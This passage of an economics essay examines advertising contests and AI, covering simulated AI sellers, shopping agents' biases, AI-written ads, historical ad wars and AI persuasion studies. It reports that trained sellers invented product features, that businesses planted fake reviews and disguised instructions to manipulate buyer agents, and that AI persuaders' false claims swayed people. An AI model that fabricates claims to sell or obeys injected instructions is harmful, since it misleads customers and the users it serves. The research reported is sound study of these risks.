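Researchers can record every false claim in a simulation and change one rule at a time, which is hard in a real market. But simulated customers know much less than real ones. In El and Zou's sales task, a model trained with text feedback described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention that material. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches and could never receive the case, notice that it was hard plastic, return it and leave a bad review. American law also prohibits deceptive trade practices, but the simulation included no regulator. El and Zou acknowledge that real users know other facts and can punish fabrication, which might make models trained on their choices more truthful.

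These restraints are stronger in sales than in elections or on social media. A shop that wants repeat customers has a reason to describe its watch cases accurately. A misled voter can't undo their vote and may wait years for another election, and someone who likes a post with an invented death toll will probably never find out. The simulations of elections and social media therefore leave out less than the simulation of sales.

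Even in shops, reputation doesn't always keep sellers honest. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay, where negative feedback rises by 44% before a seller leaves the site. When they asked their GPT-4o sellers to imagine that the current round was the last, all of them said they would sell poor products. AI that makes it easy to open a new shop under a new name could make this problem worse.

Companies that supply models can impose restraints too. El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks. But anyone who downloads Llama can avoid such a rule.

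Simulated customers may also be easier to fool than people, or may prefer the style of other models. In Yang and colleagues' tests, model buyers chose a listing with one invented feature over the honest version at least 80% of the time. That is a serious problem if AI does the shopping, but only trials on real audiences can show how far it applies to people. A better simulation of human customers would train competing sellers together, let them set their own prices and let buyers remember a bad purchase, but none of these experiments did all three.

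## Tests of AI that shops, searches and filters for its user

If AI assistants screened shoppers' email, nobody would have to delete the mattress firms' extra 50 million messages. If the assistants also compared the mattresses, a catchy advert might no longer win a sale. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that AI could end much of the competition for attention in this way. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the costs of using markets, such as finding prices and agreeing contracts, shape how people organise business. AI agents that search, negotiate and buy for people could make those costs very small.

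### Why persuasion might stop paying

Some firms profit from their customers' mistakes. Phone companies, for example, earn more when people choose contracts that don't suit how they use their phones. Shahidi and colleagues argue that an AI agent that picks the right contract removes this profit. The agent would probably also ignore adverts that carry no information, and it could filter out social media posts that merely hold its user's attention, leaving the ones the user wants to see. Companies would then benefit more from making products people want than from persuading people to buy their existing ones.

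*Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild's reply to the paper, describes two possible outcomes. Firms might move their advertising budgets into better products, or they might pay for access to agents whether or not their products suit the agents' users.

Shahidi and colleagues are themselves cautious about the result. The internet largely failed to wipe out price differences between sellers, though many economists expected it to because it made prices so easy to look up. Firms may make prices harder to compare to defeat agents, and platforms may design pages to influence them. The paper leaves the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question.

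It matters who supplies the agent, because a shop that provides one can tell it what to sell. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Salvi and colleagues, tested this on 2,012 people choosing an ebook. According to a summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), an assistant that actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored books sold far more of them than ordinary search placement did. But when the researchers offered people a choice between the book and $1, they found no significant sign that people valued the promoted books less. Adverts in chatbots raise a similar conflict of interest, and ChatGPT and Copilot are among the services that carry them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026).

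### What shopping agents buy

Even an agent with no such conflict has to choose well. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test what influences an agent's choices. Each page showed eight products of one type, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each looked at the page and bought a product to suit a typical person. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types. They shuffled the positions, changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels at random. Because the labels were random, their effect can't be due to better products being more likely to have them.

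For a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time, the chance of a purchase changed like this:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Some of this supports the hopeful case, since the agents counted sponsorship against a product, and a label warning that only a few were left never helped it sell. But sponsorship also buys a better position, which mattered a lot. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales, and with Gemini it could charge 17% more. Telling the models to ignore position didn't solve the problem, and neither did giving them a plain ranked list instead of a web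 page.

GPT-4.1 would accept a 67% higher price for an extra 0.1 stars, which rewards sellers equally for making better products and for buying fake reviews. Yet when eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the higher-rated one about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%.

The agents also didn't put unusual pressure on prices. A 1% price rise reduced sales of a product with a small market share by about 1.6% to 2.2%, which Allouah and colleagues call broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers. But they didn't test people on the same pages, and people also favour the top row and trust badges. Rothschild complains that researchers too often compare agents with a perfect shopper instead of with the humans they would replace. These results show that agents have weaknesses, but not that they shop worse than people do.

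All three models are more than a year old, but recent experiments have found similar weaknesses. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models that operate websites as a person would. On a neutral page, the models chose a given product about half the time. When the page preselected that product, they kept it about 92% of the time, or 86% when they reasoned at length.

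Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, put a money value on such influence. They offered seven models pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines, added a sentence to one listing, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With six of the cues, models chose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, yet the cues' value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. A claim that 10,000 customers chose a product may be useful information, but "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" states the same fact as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", and choosing the positive wording was among the most valuable changes a seller could make. Most of the cues had little effect on Jev, a model that outputs a probability of choosing each product instead of writing text, but the strongest claims of popularity still influenced its choices.

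### Agents on both sides of the market

In these tests the sellers couldn't respond. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave sellers agents too in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project. A customer's agent looked for a restaurant or a building contractor, asked businesses about prices and services, received offers and paid for one. The researchers valued an order at twice the average price if it met all the customer's requirements, and at zero otherwise. The larger of their two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

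When the system gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse with keyword search, though the leading models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

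Most agents contacted only a few businesses and then tended to accept the first offer, which won between 60% and 100% of the time. The third offer's win rate was usually close to zero. This hurts a customer only when a later offer would have been better, and the acceptance rates don't show how often that happened. But a restaurant facing such agents might gain more from replying a second sooner than from improving its food, and its rivals could then speed up as well. Diners get nothing from an offer that arrives a second earlier, so competition on speed would be very close to a pure contest.

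The researchers also gave some businesses fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, and text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this manipulation, and GPT-4.1 resisted most of it. GPT-4o and two small open models often paid the businesses that used it. If this pattern holds, crude deception will lose its value as agents improve. Yet in some tests Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time, so an agent that resists deception can still be poor at comparing offers.

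### Accuracy and what sellers charge

A more accurate agent may not benefit the shopper, because sellers can change their prices in response to it. In Guo and colleagues' model, an accurate shortlist left some shoppers worse off. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, found another gap between accuracy and benefit, using a real language model as the buyer.

In Ning's experiment, two sellers offered subscriptions with monthly charges, usage fees, free allowances and credits. Each seller could choose a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three ways to describe the same fees: plainly, with the clauses reordered, or in units that the buyer had to convert. Ning ran all 81 combinations in 48 scenarios, with Qwen3-8B as the buyer. In one version, the model turned each contract into a calculation, and a program computed the totals and picked the better deal. In the other, the model received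 the correct totals and made the choice itself.

| | Calculator | Correct totals supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that were the best available | 84.0% | 68.6% |
| Consumer surplus, all 81 combinations counted equally | 31.4 | 26.5 |
| Consumer surplus once sellers adjust | 32.9 | 53.1 |
| Sellers' combined profit once they adjust | 49.4 | 34.9 |

The last two rows come from calculating which choices neither seller would want to change, given how the buyer had behaved. Ning didn't observe any sellers adjusting. With the calculator, both sellers add 4 a month and reorder the clauses, but neither adds anything with the correct totals.

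The calculator made no arithmetic errors, but the model sometimes entered the wrong calculation, for instance by leaving out part of a contract. Suppose one seller adds a markup of 4 and reorders the clauses in its description. If the other seller also adds 4, it earns an average of 17.7 with a plain description and 28.2 with a reordered one. If it keeps the reordered description but drops the markup, it earns 20.4. The buyer's remaining mistakes therefore made both the markup and the awkward reordering worthwhile. When the buyer has the correct totals, a seller facing the same rival does best with no markup and a plain description.

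Consumers gain 20 points from the correct totals, but most of that comes out of sellers' profits. The gain for everyone combined is only 5.6 points, so even in this market the confusion mainly transfers money from consumers to sellers.

The size of the advantage is very uncertain. When Ning resampled the scenarios and recalculated the sellers' choices, the difference ranged from 13.3 in favour of the calculator to 33.8 in favour of the correct totals. The buyer was a weak model with a tight limit on its reasoning. Ning proves that if a buyer always worked out the true cost and chose the best offer, no seller would pay anything extra to confuse it, so stronger models may remove this problem. Until then, an agent's score on a fixed set of offers is a poor guide to what its users will gain, because sellers can learn which of its mistakes are profitable.

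### Writing pages for AI to recommend

Sellers can change their pages as well as their prices. Businesses have long used search engine optimisation to climb Google's rankings, and some now edit their pages so that chatbots will recommend them. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one seller's product description, using rivals' market shares as a guide but without inventing features. The seller's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. The other seven sellers left their descriptions unchanged, so these results show the effect of only one seller rewriting.

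In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when rivals do the same. They collected more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents about shopping, video games, books, news, debates and general questions. GPT-4o mini rewrote documents, for example by adding statistics or making them sound more authoritative. A model then answered each query from a small set of documents, and the researchers measured how much earlier it cited the rewritten one.

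With GPT-4o mini giving the answers, the rewriting brought a statistically significant improvement in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku it brought none. The best result came from putting a summary at the top of a shopping page, which moved the page up by an average of 0.36 places. Placing the page first among the documents that the model received moved it up by 2.77 places. In contest terms, position was much more decisive than wording, so sellers have much more reason to keep competing for search rankings than to spend money on rewriting.

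Puerto and colleagues then increased the number of adopters from one document in ten to all ten. For the two most successful methods, the average gain shrank steadily towards zero. The same happened to the mattress firms, but here the measure almost guarantees it, because one document can move up the order only if another moves down. The experiment recorded the order of citations, not the quality of the answers, so it can't show whether readers were better off.

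Dishonest methods can leave sellers worse off than when they started. Fredrik Nestaas, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr studied pages containing text meant to make an AI promote one product and disparage its competitors. According to Buecheler and colleagues' description of the study, this works for a single seller, but every product is recommended less often as more sellers try it.

### Has the contest ended, shrunk or moved?

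The evidence best fits a contest that is shifting from persuading people to persuading their agents. Scarcity labels and invented awards have little effect on a good agent, but a high position, a shop's badge or a fast reply can have a large one. The contest may also be shrinking, but no experiment has measured how much sellers spend in total when their customers use agents.

How much of that spending is wasted will depend on what it is for. If sellers bid against each other for the top row, their money is simply transferred to the platform, unless they also spend real effort on winning the place. A restaurant that buys computers only to reply before its rivals uses up real resources. Spending on lower prices or better food benefits the customer, and agents that compared offers properly would push sellers towards it.

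Sellers may also have to repeat some of the work when a model changes. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. Any seller that had fitted its listings to the preview would have had to start again.

Shoppers could still benefit from an agent that is swayed by badges and position as often as they are. It would not improve their purchases, but it would save them the time they would have spent reading adverts.

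## What happened when rivals advertised before generative AI

Companies have spent heavily on competing adverts for more than a century, so economists can look in real markets for the waste that Marshall and Pigou described. The best studies combine years of sales records with an accident that changed who saw which adverts. They cover adverts written by people, many for television, but they can also measure what happened to the advertiser's rivals, which a trial on a single firm usually can't.

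### Telling stolen sales from new ones

To distinguish business stealing from market expansion, researchers have to measure how an advert for one brand changes its rivals' sales as well as its own. They usually express these effects as elasticities, the percentage change in sales from a 1% increase in advertising. With an elasticity of 0.05, 10% more advertising raises sales by 0.5%.

Comparing advertising with sales gives a wrong estimate of what adverts do, because firms advertise most where and when people are already inclined to buy. Rivals' reactions add to the error, as Sinkinson and Starc (2017) explain in *Ask Your Doctor?*, a study of cholesterol drugs. Suppose demand for Lipitor rises in one city. Its maker advertises more there, and the maker of Crestor, a rival drug, responds by advertising more too. The data then show more Crestor adverts alongside higher Lipitor sales, as if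 Crestor's adverts had helped Lipitor.

One solution uses the borders between American television regions. Households on either side of a border live similar lives but see different adverts, so researchers can compare sales on the two sides when advertising rises on only one. This works if people mostly shop on their own side. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) cite a check of more than 84,000 cigarette and e-cigarette purchases by households near these borders, which found that only 3% were made outside the household's own region.

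Shapiro and colleagues estimated the effect of television adverts for 288 brands of groceries and household goods. The median elasticity was 0.030 in a simple comparison, but fell by more than half, to 0.014, once they allowed for differences between stores, seasons and months.

### Colas, baby food and painkillers

The best-known example of adverts that cancel out is the "cola war" of the early 1980s. Coca-Cola more than doubled its advertising between 1981 and 1984, and PepsiCo responded by doubling its own. A newspaper column, The Daily Star's *Why AI may fail to unlock the productivity puzzle*, uses this as a warning about AI, on the grounds that the two companies' relative market shares hardly changed. The column relies on a Harvard Business School case, which Yoffie and Kim (2010) updated in *Cola Wars Continue*. Its figures for the American market look like this:

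| | 1980 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola's share of soft drinks | 35.9% | 39.5% |
| PepsiCo's share | 27.8% | 30.3% |
| All other makers' share | 36.3% | 30.2% |
| Total sold, billions of cases | 5.18 | 6.39 |
| Coca-Cola's operating margin on drinks | 11.1% | 11.6% |
| PepsiCo's operating margin on drinks | 10.3% | 10.4% |

The column is right that the two companies' relative position barely changed. Coca-Cola had 56.4% of their combined sales in 1980 and 56.6% in 1985. But both companies gained share from smaller makers in a growing market, and each ended up selling about a third more cases, which two mattress firms splitting a fixed market could not both have done.

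Profits are better evidence of waste than market shares. After inflation, Coca-Cola's operating profit on drinks was about the same in 1985 as in 1980, and PepsiCo's was roughly a tenth lower, despite selling more cases. Advertising probably explains some of this, but the companies were also cutting prices so often that shoppers came to expect discounts, so some of the profit they gave up went to customers.

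Other changes at the time make it hard to isolate the effect of the adverts. Coca-Cola launched Diet Coke in 1982, and by 1985 the drink had 6.8% of the market, nearly twice the company's total gain in share. The company had also switched to a cheaper sweetener. Coca-Cola and Pepsi may not have been competing as hard as they could. Gasmi, Laffont and Vuong (1992) studied their behaviour from 1968 to 1986 and could not reject the hypothesis that the companies were colluding in some way.

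In more recent British data, Coke's adverts slightly increased demand for Pepsi, so the two brands' adverts don't appear to cancel out. In *The Effects of Sin Taxes and Advertising Restrictions in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, Abi-Rafeh, Dubois and colleagues (2025) matched the television that households watched to what they bought between 2010 and 2016. They estimated that 1% more advertising for Regular Coke raised demand for Regular Coke by 0.12% and for Regular Pepsi by 0.02%. But a larger market for sugary drinks isn't clearly good for the public, since people may already drink more sugar than they would choose to if they fully considered their health.

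Baby food comes closer to the mattress example, because adverts don't persuade people to have more babies. McGraw Hill's *The Advertising Dilemma*, a textbook supplement based on newspaper reports, describes how Beech-Nut planned to double its advertising in the mid-1980s while Gerber raised its own by 50%. Gerber bought network television time, although only about 4% of American households had a baby. But the competition began with new products, including a Beech-Nut range for babies of different ages, so parents may have benefited.

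Adverts that attack a competitor can be a poor investment for the two brands taken together, even if they are profitable for the attacker. *Push-Me Pull-You*, a 2012 paper on American painkillers, used every television advert for them from 2001 to 2005 to work out which brands attacked which. It found that an attack did only half as much for the advertiser's own image as an advert that praised its product, and that it harmed the target more than it helped the attacker. Other painkiller brands benefited substantially from the attacks.

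### Paying for customers who were already coming

Someone who searches for "eBay shoes" is probably trying to reach eBay, and the free results will include a link to it. eBay used to pay for an advert above those results anyway. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, had eBay switch such adverts off. Their supplement reports that clicks from Microsoft's search engine fell by 5.6%, without adjusting for the time of year. They concluded that adverts on eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit, because people clicked on the free link instead.

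They also tested adverts on searches that didn't mention eBay. These brought in new and occasional users, but most of the money went on clicks from regular users who would have bought anyway, so the average return was negative. Ordinary reports had made the adverts look much more profitable, because people who are about to buy something also tend to click on adverts for it.

A smaller brand may have more reason to buy adverts on its own name, since a rival can buy them too. *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search* reports experiments by Simonov, Nosko and Rao with thousands of brands on Bing. When no rival was advertising, a brand's own advert increased its clicks by only 1% to 4%. When rivals advertised below the brand's own advert, they took 1% to 5% of its clicks. But rivals took 18% to 42% of the clicks from brands that didn't advertise.

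Suppose 100,000 people a month search for one of our mattress firms by name. If its competitor buys an advert on that name and the firm doesn't respond, the firm could lose between 18,000 and 42,000 clicks. Paying for the top place cuts the loss to 5,000 at most. If both firms advertise on each other's names and pay to defend their own, they end up close to where they started, except that each now pays for clicks it used to get free. Most of that money is a transfer to the search engine, so society loses much less than the firms do.

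The 18–42% range comes from brands that had chosen not to advertise, and these may differ from other brands. In *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, Simonov and Hill removed brands' links from the top paid position at random and found a smaller loss, of 6% to 15% of traffic. They also found that 46% of people who clicked on a rival's advert were back at the search page within 30 seconds, compared with at most 6% of those who clicked on the brand they had searched for. Rivals therefore take fewer customers than clicks, and many of those clicks waste the searcher's time.

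### Drug adverts that helped competitors

American drug companies can advertise prescription drugs directly to the public. Bradley Shapiro, who also worked on the television study, used the border method to study antidepressant adverts in *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals* (2018). He found that one brand's adverts raised its own sales and, by a smaller amount, its rivals' sales. This is almost the opposite of the arms race between near-identical products that critics have described.

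The way people get these drugs explains why. Adverts must by law include the risks, and they are mostly about the illness and how the treatment works. A viewer may recognise the symptoms but forget the brand, then see a doctor who prescribes a different drug. Each company's adverts therefore lead to some sales for its rivals, which gives it a reason to let them advertise instead. Shapiro found that companies did advertise less where their rivals advertised more.

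Antidepressant makers face the reverse of the mattress firms' dilemma, since they would be better off if they all advertised more. In Shapiro's simulation, a cooperative that set advertising for the whole industry would buy four times as much of it as competing firms do. Antidepressant sales would be 18% higher and industry profits 14% higher. Shapiro treats these figures as upper limits. He also found that weaker methods, which don't control for national trends or lasting differences between regions, make it look as though the adverts mainly take sales from rivals. Some of the older evidence for advertising wars may have the same flaw.

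The results for statins, which are cholesterol drugs, were more mixed. Sinkinson and Starc used two interruptions to advertising in 2008 to separate the effect of a drug's own adverts from the effect of its rivals' adverts. Before elections, political adverts displaced drug adverts in some places. Lipitor's maker also stopped advertising the drug from April to August, after complaints in Congress that its adverts were misleading. The adverts featured Robert Jarvik, who developed an artificial heart but was not a licensed cardiologist.

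A drug's revenue had an elasticity of 0.076 with respect to its own adverts and −0.055 with respect to its rivals'. If one company advertised 10% more, its revenue would rise by about 0.76%. If its rivals also advertised 10% more, its revenue would rise by only about 0.21%, so by this rough calculation their adverts would cancel 72% of its gain. Drugs that nobody advertised, many of them cheap generics, would gain about 0.19%.

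Both studies found that adverts brought new patients into treatment. They differ in how much the advertised brands took from each other, which was probably more for statins because they are close substitutes. Patients often have to try several antidepressants before one suits them, which weakens the link between the brand advertised and the brand they end up taking.

Whether new patients are a benefit depends on the drug. Sinkinson and Starc concluded that statin adverts were worthwhile for society because the value of treating more people outweighed the waste from business stealing. In *Promoting Wellness*, Shapiro (2022) found that 10% more antidepressant advertising led to $32 million of new prescriptions, followed by a fall in missed work worth about $770 million. The second figure is so much larger than the first that its exact size deserves some scepticism. But if the adverts were driving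 unsuitable patients to treatment, adverse effects should have increased, and he found no increase.

### Adverts that lose money even without a rival

The 288 brands in the television study are more typical of everyday advertising, and most seemed to get very little for their money. Two-thirds of the estimated elasticities were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The median brand had sales of $341 million a year and spent $10.5 million on television adverts. With an elasticity of 0.014, spending another $1.05 million would raise such a brand's sales by about $480,000. If the brand keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it recovers $143,000, a loss of 86% on the extra advertising.

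Shapiro and colleagues calculated the return on each week's adverts and found a median loss of 88%, with negative returns for more than 80% of brands. About a third of brands did better than they would have without advertising at all, though for most brands the uncertainty was too large to tell.

A typical brand in the television study could make more money by cutting its advertising, whatever its rivals did. That spending is wasteful, but it differs from the waste in the contest models, where each firm, like the mattress firms, would do worse by stopping alone. The effects of rivals' adverts on a brand's sales were centred on zero. These adverts significantly raised sales for about 10% of brands and significantly lowered them for another 10%, so some brands do lose sales to rivals' advertising, but this isn't the general pattern.

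Contest models predict much less spending than the median brand's 2.8% of sales. To maximize profit, a firm should spend a share of its sales equal to its profit margin multiplied by its advertising elasticity, which here is 0.3 × 0.014, or about 0.4%. The median brand spent nearly seven times that. People in Sheremeta's experiments also overspent in contests, but by much less.

Shapiro and colleagues suggest more ordinary explanations. A marketing manager who proves that the adverts don't work may lose their job. Companies may also trust published studies. The average elasticities in those studies exceed 0.15, perhaps because journals prefer large effects. Some of the adverts may pay off in ways Shapiro and colleagues missed, since their study covered established products and effects within about a year, and they calculated profits on the assumption that rivals would not change their advertising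 in response.

Small effects make advertising look both less harmful and more wasteful. An advert that hardly changes what people buy can't do much to push them into bad purchases, but it still takes work to make and time to watch. The money companies pay for airtime supports the programmes, so an advert that is a bad investment for a food company can still subsidise viewers. Television adverts cost American companies $66 billion in 2019, while one estimate that Shapiro and colleagues cite implies that people would pay $135 billion a year to keep television.

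### Opposing political campaigns

An election is closer to the textbook contest than the soft drinks market is, because the prize stays the same however much the candidates advertise. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) used the border method to study the American presidential campaigns from 2004 to 2012. The total amount of advertising had almost no effect on how many people voted, so it did little to expand the market. But when one side's lead in adverts grew by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between places), its lead in votes grew by about half a percentage point.

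Matching an opponent's adverts therefore cancels most of their effect on the result. But campaigns don't match each other everywhere, and a small difference can decide a close election. *Advertising Effects in Presidential Elections* (Gordon and Hartmann, 2013) estimated that with no adverts in 2000, and everything else the same, three states would have changed sides and Al Gore would have become president.

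That makes it hard to call political adverts a simple waste. They may determine who governs, which matters far more than the money, though these results don't suggest that the side with more adverts is the better choice. Vote shares also can't show whether voters learned anything. The evidence is clearer that campaigns had a harmful side effect on people who might otherwise have sought treatment. Sinkinson and Starc found that drug sales fell where political adverts crowded out drug adverts during the 2008 primaries.

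### What happened when adverts stopped

An advertising ban affects all rivals at once, so it comes closer than any other event to showing the all-adopter effect in reverse. The most famous example is the American ban on television and radio adverts for cigarettes, which took effect in January 1971. In 1969 the tobacco companies had offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress would exempt them from antitrust law. Firms in the mattress sellers' dilemma would be expected to make such an offer, since none of them would gain by stopping on its own.

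At first the ban saved cigarette companies money. According to the Federal Trade Commission, their spending on advertising and promotion fell from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971, and the industry's profits rose. But the companies kept competing, moving money into print, billboards and promotions. By 1975 they were spending $491 million, about as much as in 1970 after inflation.

The ban can't show what cigarette adverts did alone, because it also removed most of the warnings about smoking. Since 1967, regulators had required stations that ran cigarette adverts to give free airtime to these warnings, and consumption had fallen while they were on air. Once the adverts stopped, stations no longer had to show the warnings. Cigarette consumption per adult rose slightly in the first years after the ban, but that doesn't establish that the adverts had only moved smokers between brands.

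A later study, *The Effect of Tobacco Advertising Bans on Tobacco Consumption* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 2000), compared 22 rich countries and found that comprehensive bans reduced smoking, while partial bans made little difference. If so, cigarette adverts expand the market, and companies banned from some media can largely replace them with others.

The American ban also seems to have protected the biggest brands. Eckard (1991) found that market shares became more stable afterwards and that the leading brands stopped losing share. Smaller brands had apparently been using television to catch up. An agreement to stop advertising can therefore save established firms money partly by making them harder to challenge.

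For colas and statins, economists have simulated bans instead. Abi-Rafeh and colleagues estimate that banning adverts for sugary colas would reduce the sugar people get from drinks by 2.7%, compared with about 16.5% for a tax on the drinks. Sinkinson and Starc's 2015 working paper predicted that banning drug adverts aimed at consumers would modestly reduce sales of statins, including unadvertised ones. Both results depend on models of how companies and customers would respond, so they are weaker evidence than results from a real ban.

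### How far this applies to AI-made adverts

The results about position should apply best to advertising made with generative AI. A rival's link at the top of a search page takes clicks mainly because of where it is, so companies would still need to defend that place even if their adverts were better written. Similarly, AI can make a television advert cheaper to produce, but it can't add airtime to the breaks in a popular programme. If every company's adverts improved, some of the gain would probably go to the owners of the airtime, as companies bid more for it.

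The very low returns on television are less likely to carry over to adverts targeted by AI, because companies bought television adverts in bulk and aimed them at whole regions. eBay's results suggest that if AI could identify the new and occasional users who respond to adverts, a company could stop paying to reach everyone else and spend less in total. But a system that learns only from clicks and sales would tend to target regular customers, since they click and buy the most. The company would then repeat eBay's mistake of paying to reach people who would have bought anyway. To avoid this, a company has to withhold adverts from some people at random and see whether they buy less.

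AI shopping agents might cause advertisers to share the benefits of their adverts with rivals, as doctors did with antidepressants. An advert could make someone want a new mattress and ask an agent to find one, and the agent might choose a different brand. Advertisers might then spend less on adverts. This would require agents that judge products on their merits, which many of those tested so far do only imperfectly.

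The statin estimates can also show why stronger adverts need not be more wasteful. If AI doubled every effect, a company that advertised 10% more would gain about 1.5% in revenue by acting alone, but about 0.4% if its rivals did the same. The rivals would still cancel 72% of the gain. That proportion would change only if AI also changed who responds. AI could expand the market by finding people with untreated high cholesterol, or take business from rivals by finding people who already use their drugs. A sale is worth about the same to the company either way, so a system that maximises sales would target whichever group was easier to persuade.

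## Experiments on AI persuasion and AI-written advertising

In 2024 Meta tested a model that had learned to write adverts from people's clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how it was trained. Many advertisers had run several texts with the same picture and target audience, so Meta could see which wording got more clicks. The researchers trained one model to predict which of two texts would get more clicks, then trained another, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, to write texts that the first model scored highly.

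An advertiser who uses the tool types in some text, gets suggested variations and picks which ones to run. A ten-week trial randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new model or an older one that imitated examples of good adverts. The new model raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%, with an uncertainty range from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with the new model also made 18.5% more variations. Facebook favours the variations that do best, so part of the gain may come from having more to choose from. Both groups had AI, so the trial doesn't show how either model compares with a human copywriter.

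Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kapoor and Kumar and a 2026 study by Reisenbichler and co-authors as evidence that AI-made personalised adverts and sponsored-search content can improve engagement and conversion (the share of people who buy or sign up). Guo and colleagues don't say how large these gains are.

### Why a gain in clicks may not be a gain for the market

Jiang and colleagues measured clicks instead of purchases because purchases are so rare that the figures vary widely by chance. But eBay's experiments found that people who click on an advert would often have bought anyway, and a catchy line can make people curious without making them want the product.

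Even a trial that counted purchases could mislead. In the first mattress example, the firms split the market $60 million to $40 million when only one had the AI tool. A researcher who had assigned the tool by coin toss would find a difference of $20 million between the firms. That is twice the $10 million that the firm with the tool gained, and total sales did not rise.

This problem probably affects Meta's click figures less, because people can easily click on several adverts but rarely buy more than one mattress. To measure market expansion, researchers would have to give the tool to every seller in some regions and to none in others, then compare total sales.

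The gain in clicks might also shrink as the tool spreads, because adverts written by the same model could start to sound alike and stand out less. Jiang and colleagues mention the variety of adverts on the platform as a topic for later work.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

A persuader can do much more in a conversation than in a line of advertising text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a single message it had written. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI conversations with those led by the best human persuaders they could find. The study, first published in June 2026, covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

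In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The results, in points on the 100-point scale, were:

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
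|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

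The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted how far people's views moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People were hardly any more likely to think a persuader had made things up when more of its claims were false.

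This is worrying for a contest between AIs, because human rivals are limited partly by the time it takes to type each fact. Readers' patience would presumably still set some limit, but the experiments don't show where that limit is when two rivals each make 37 claims.

In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 people had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more than the comparison group, and people who had talked to canvassers gave about 7p more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity.

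Turner's example of the talented fundraiser applies here. Participants could either give to Save the Children or keep the money, so the result doesn't show what happens when several charities have the same AI. The charities might raise more in total, or they might just take donations from each other.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when people received another £1 about four and a half months later. A campaign would therefore gain most by talking to voters repeatedly and close to the election, and its opponents would have the same incentive.

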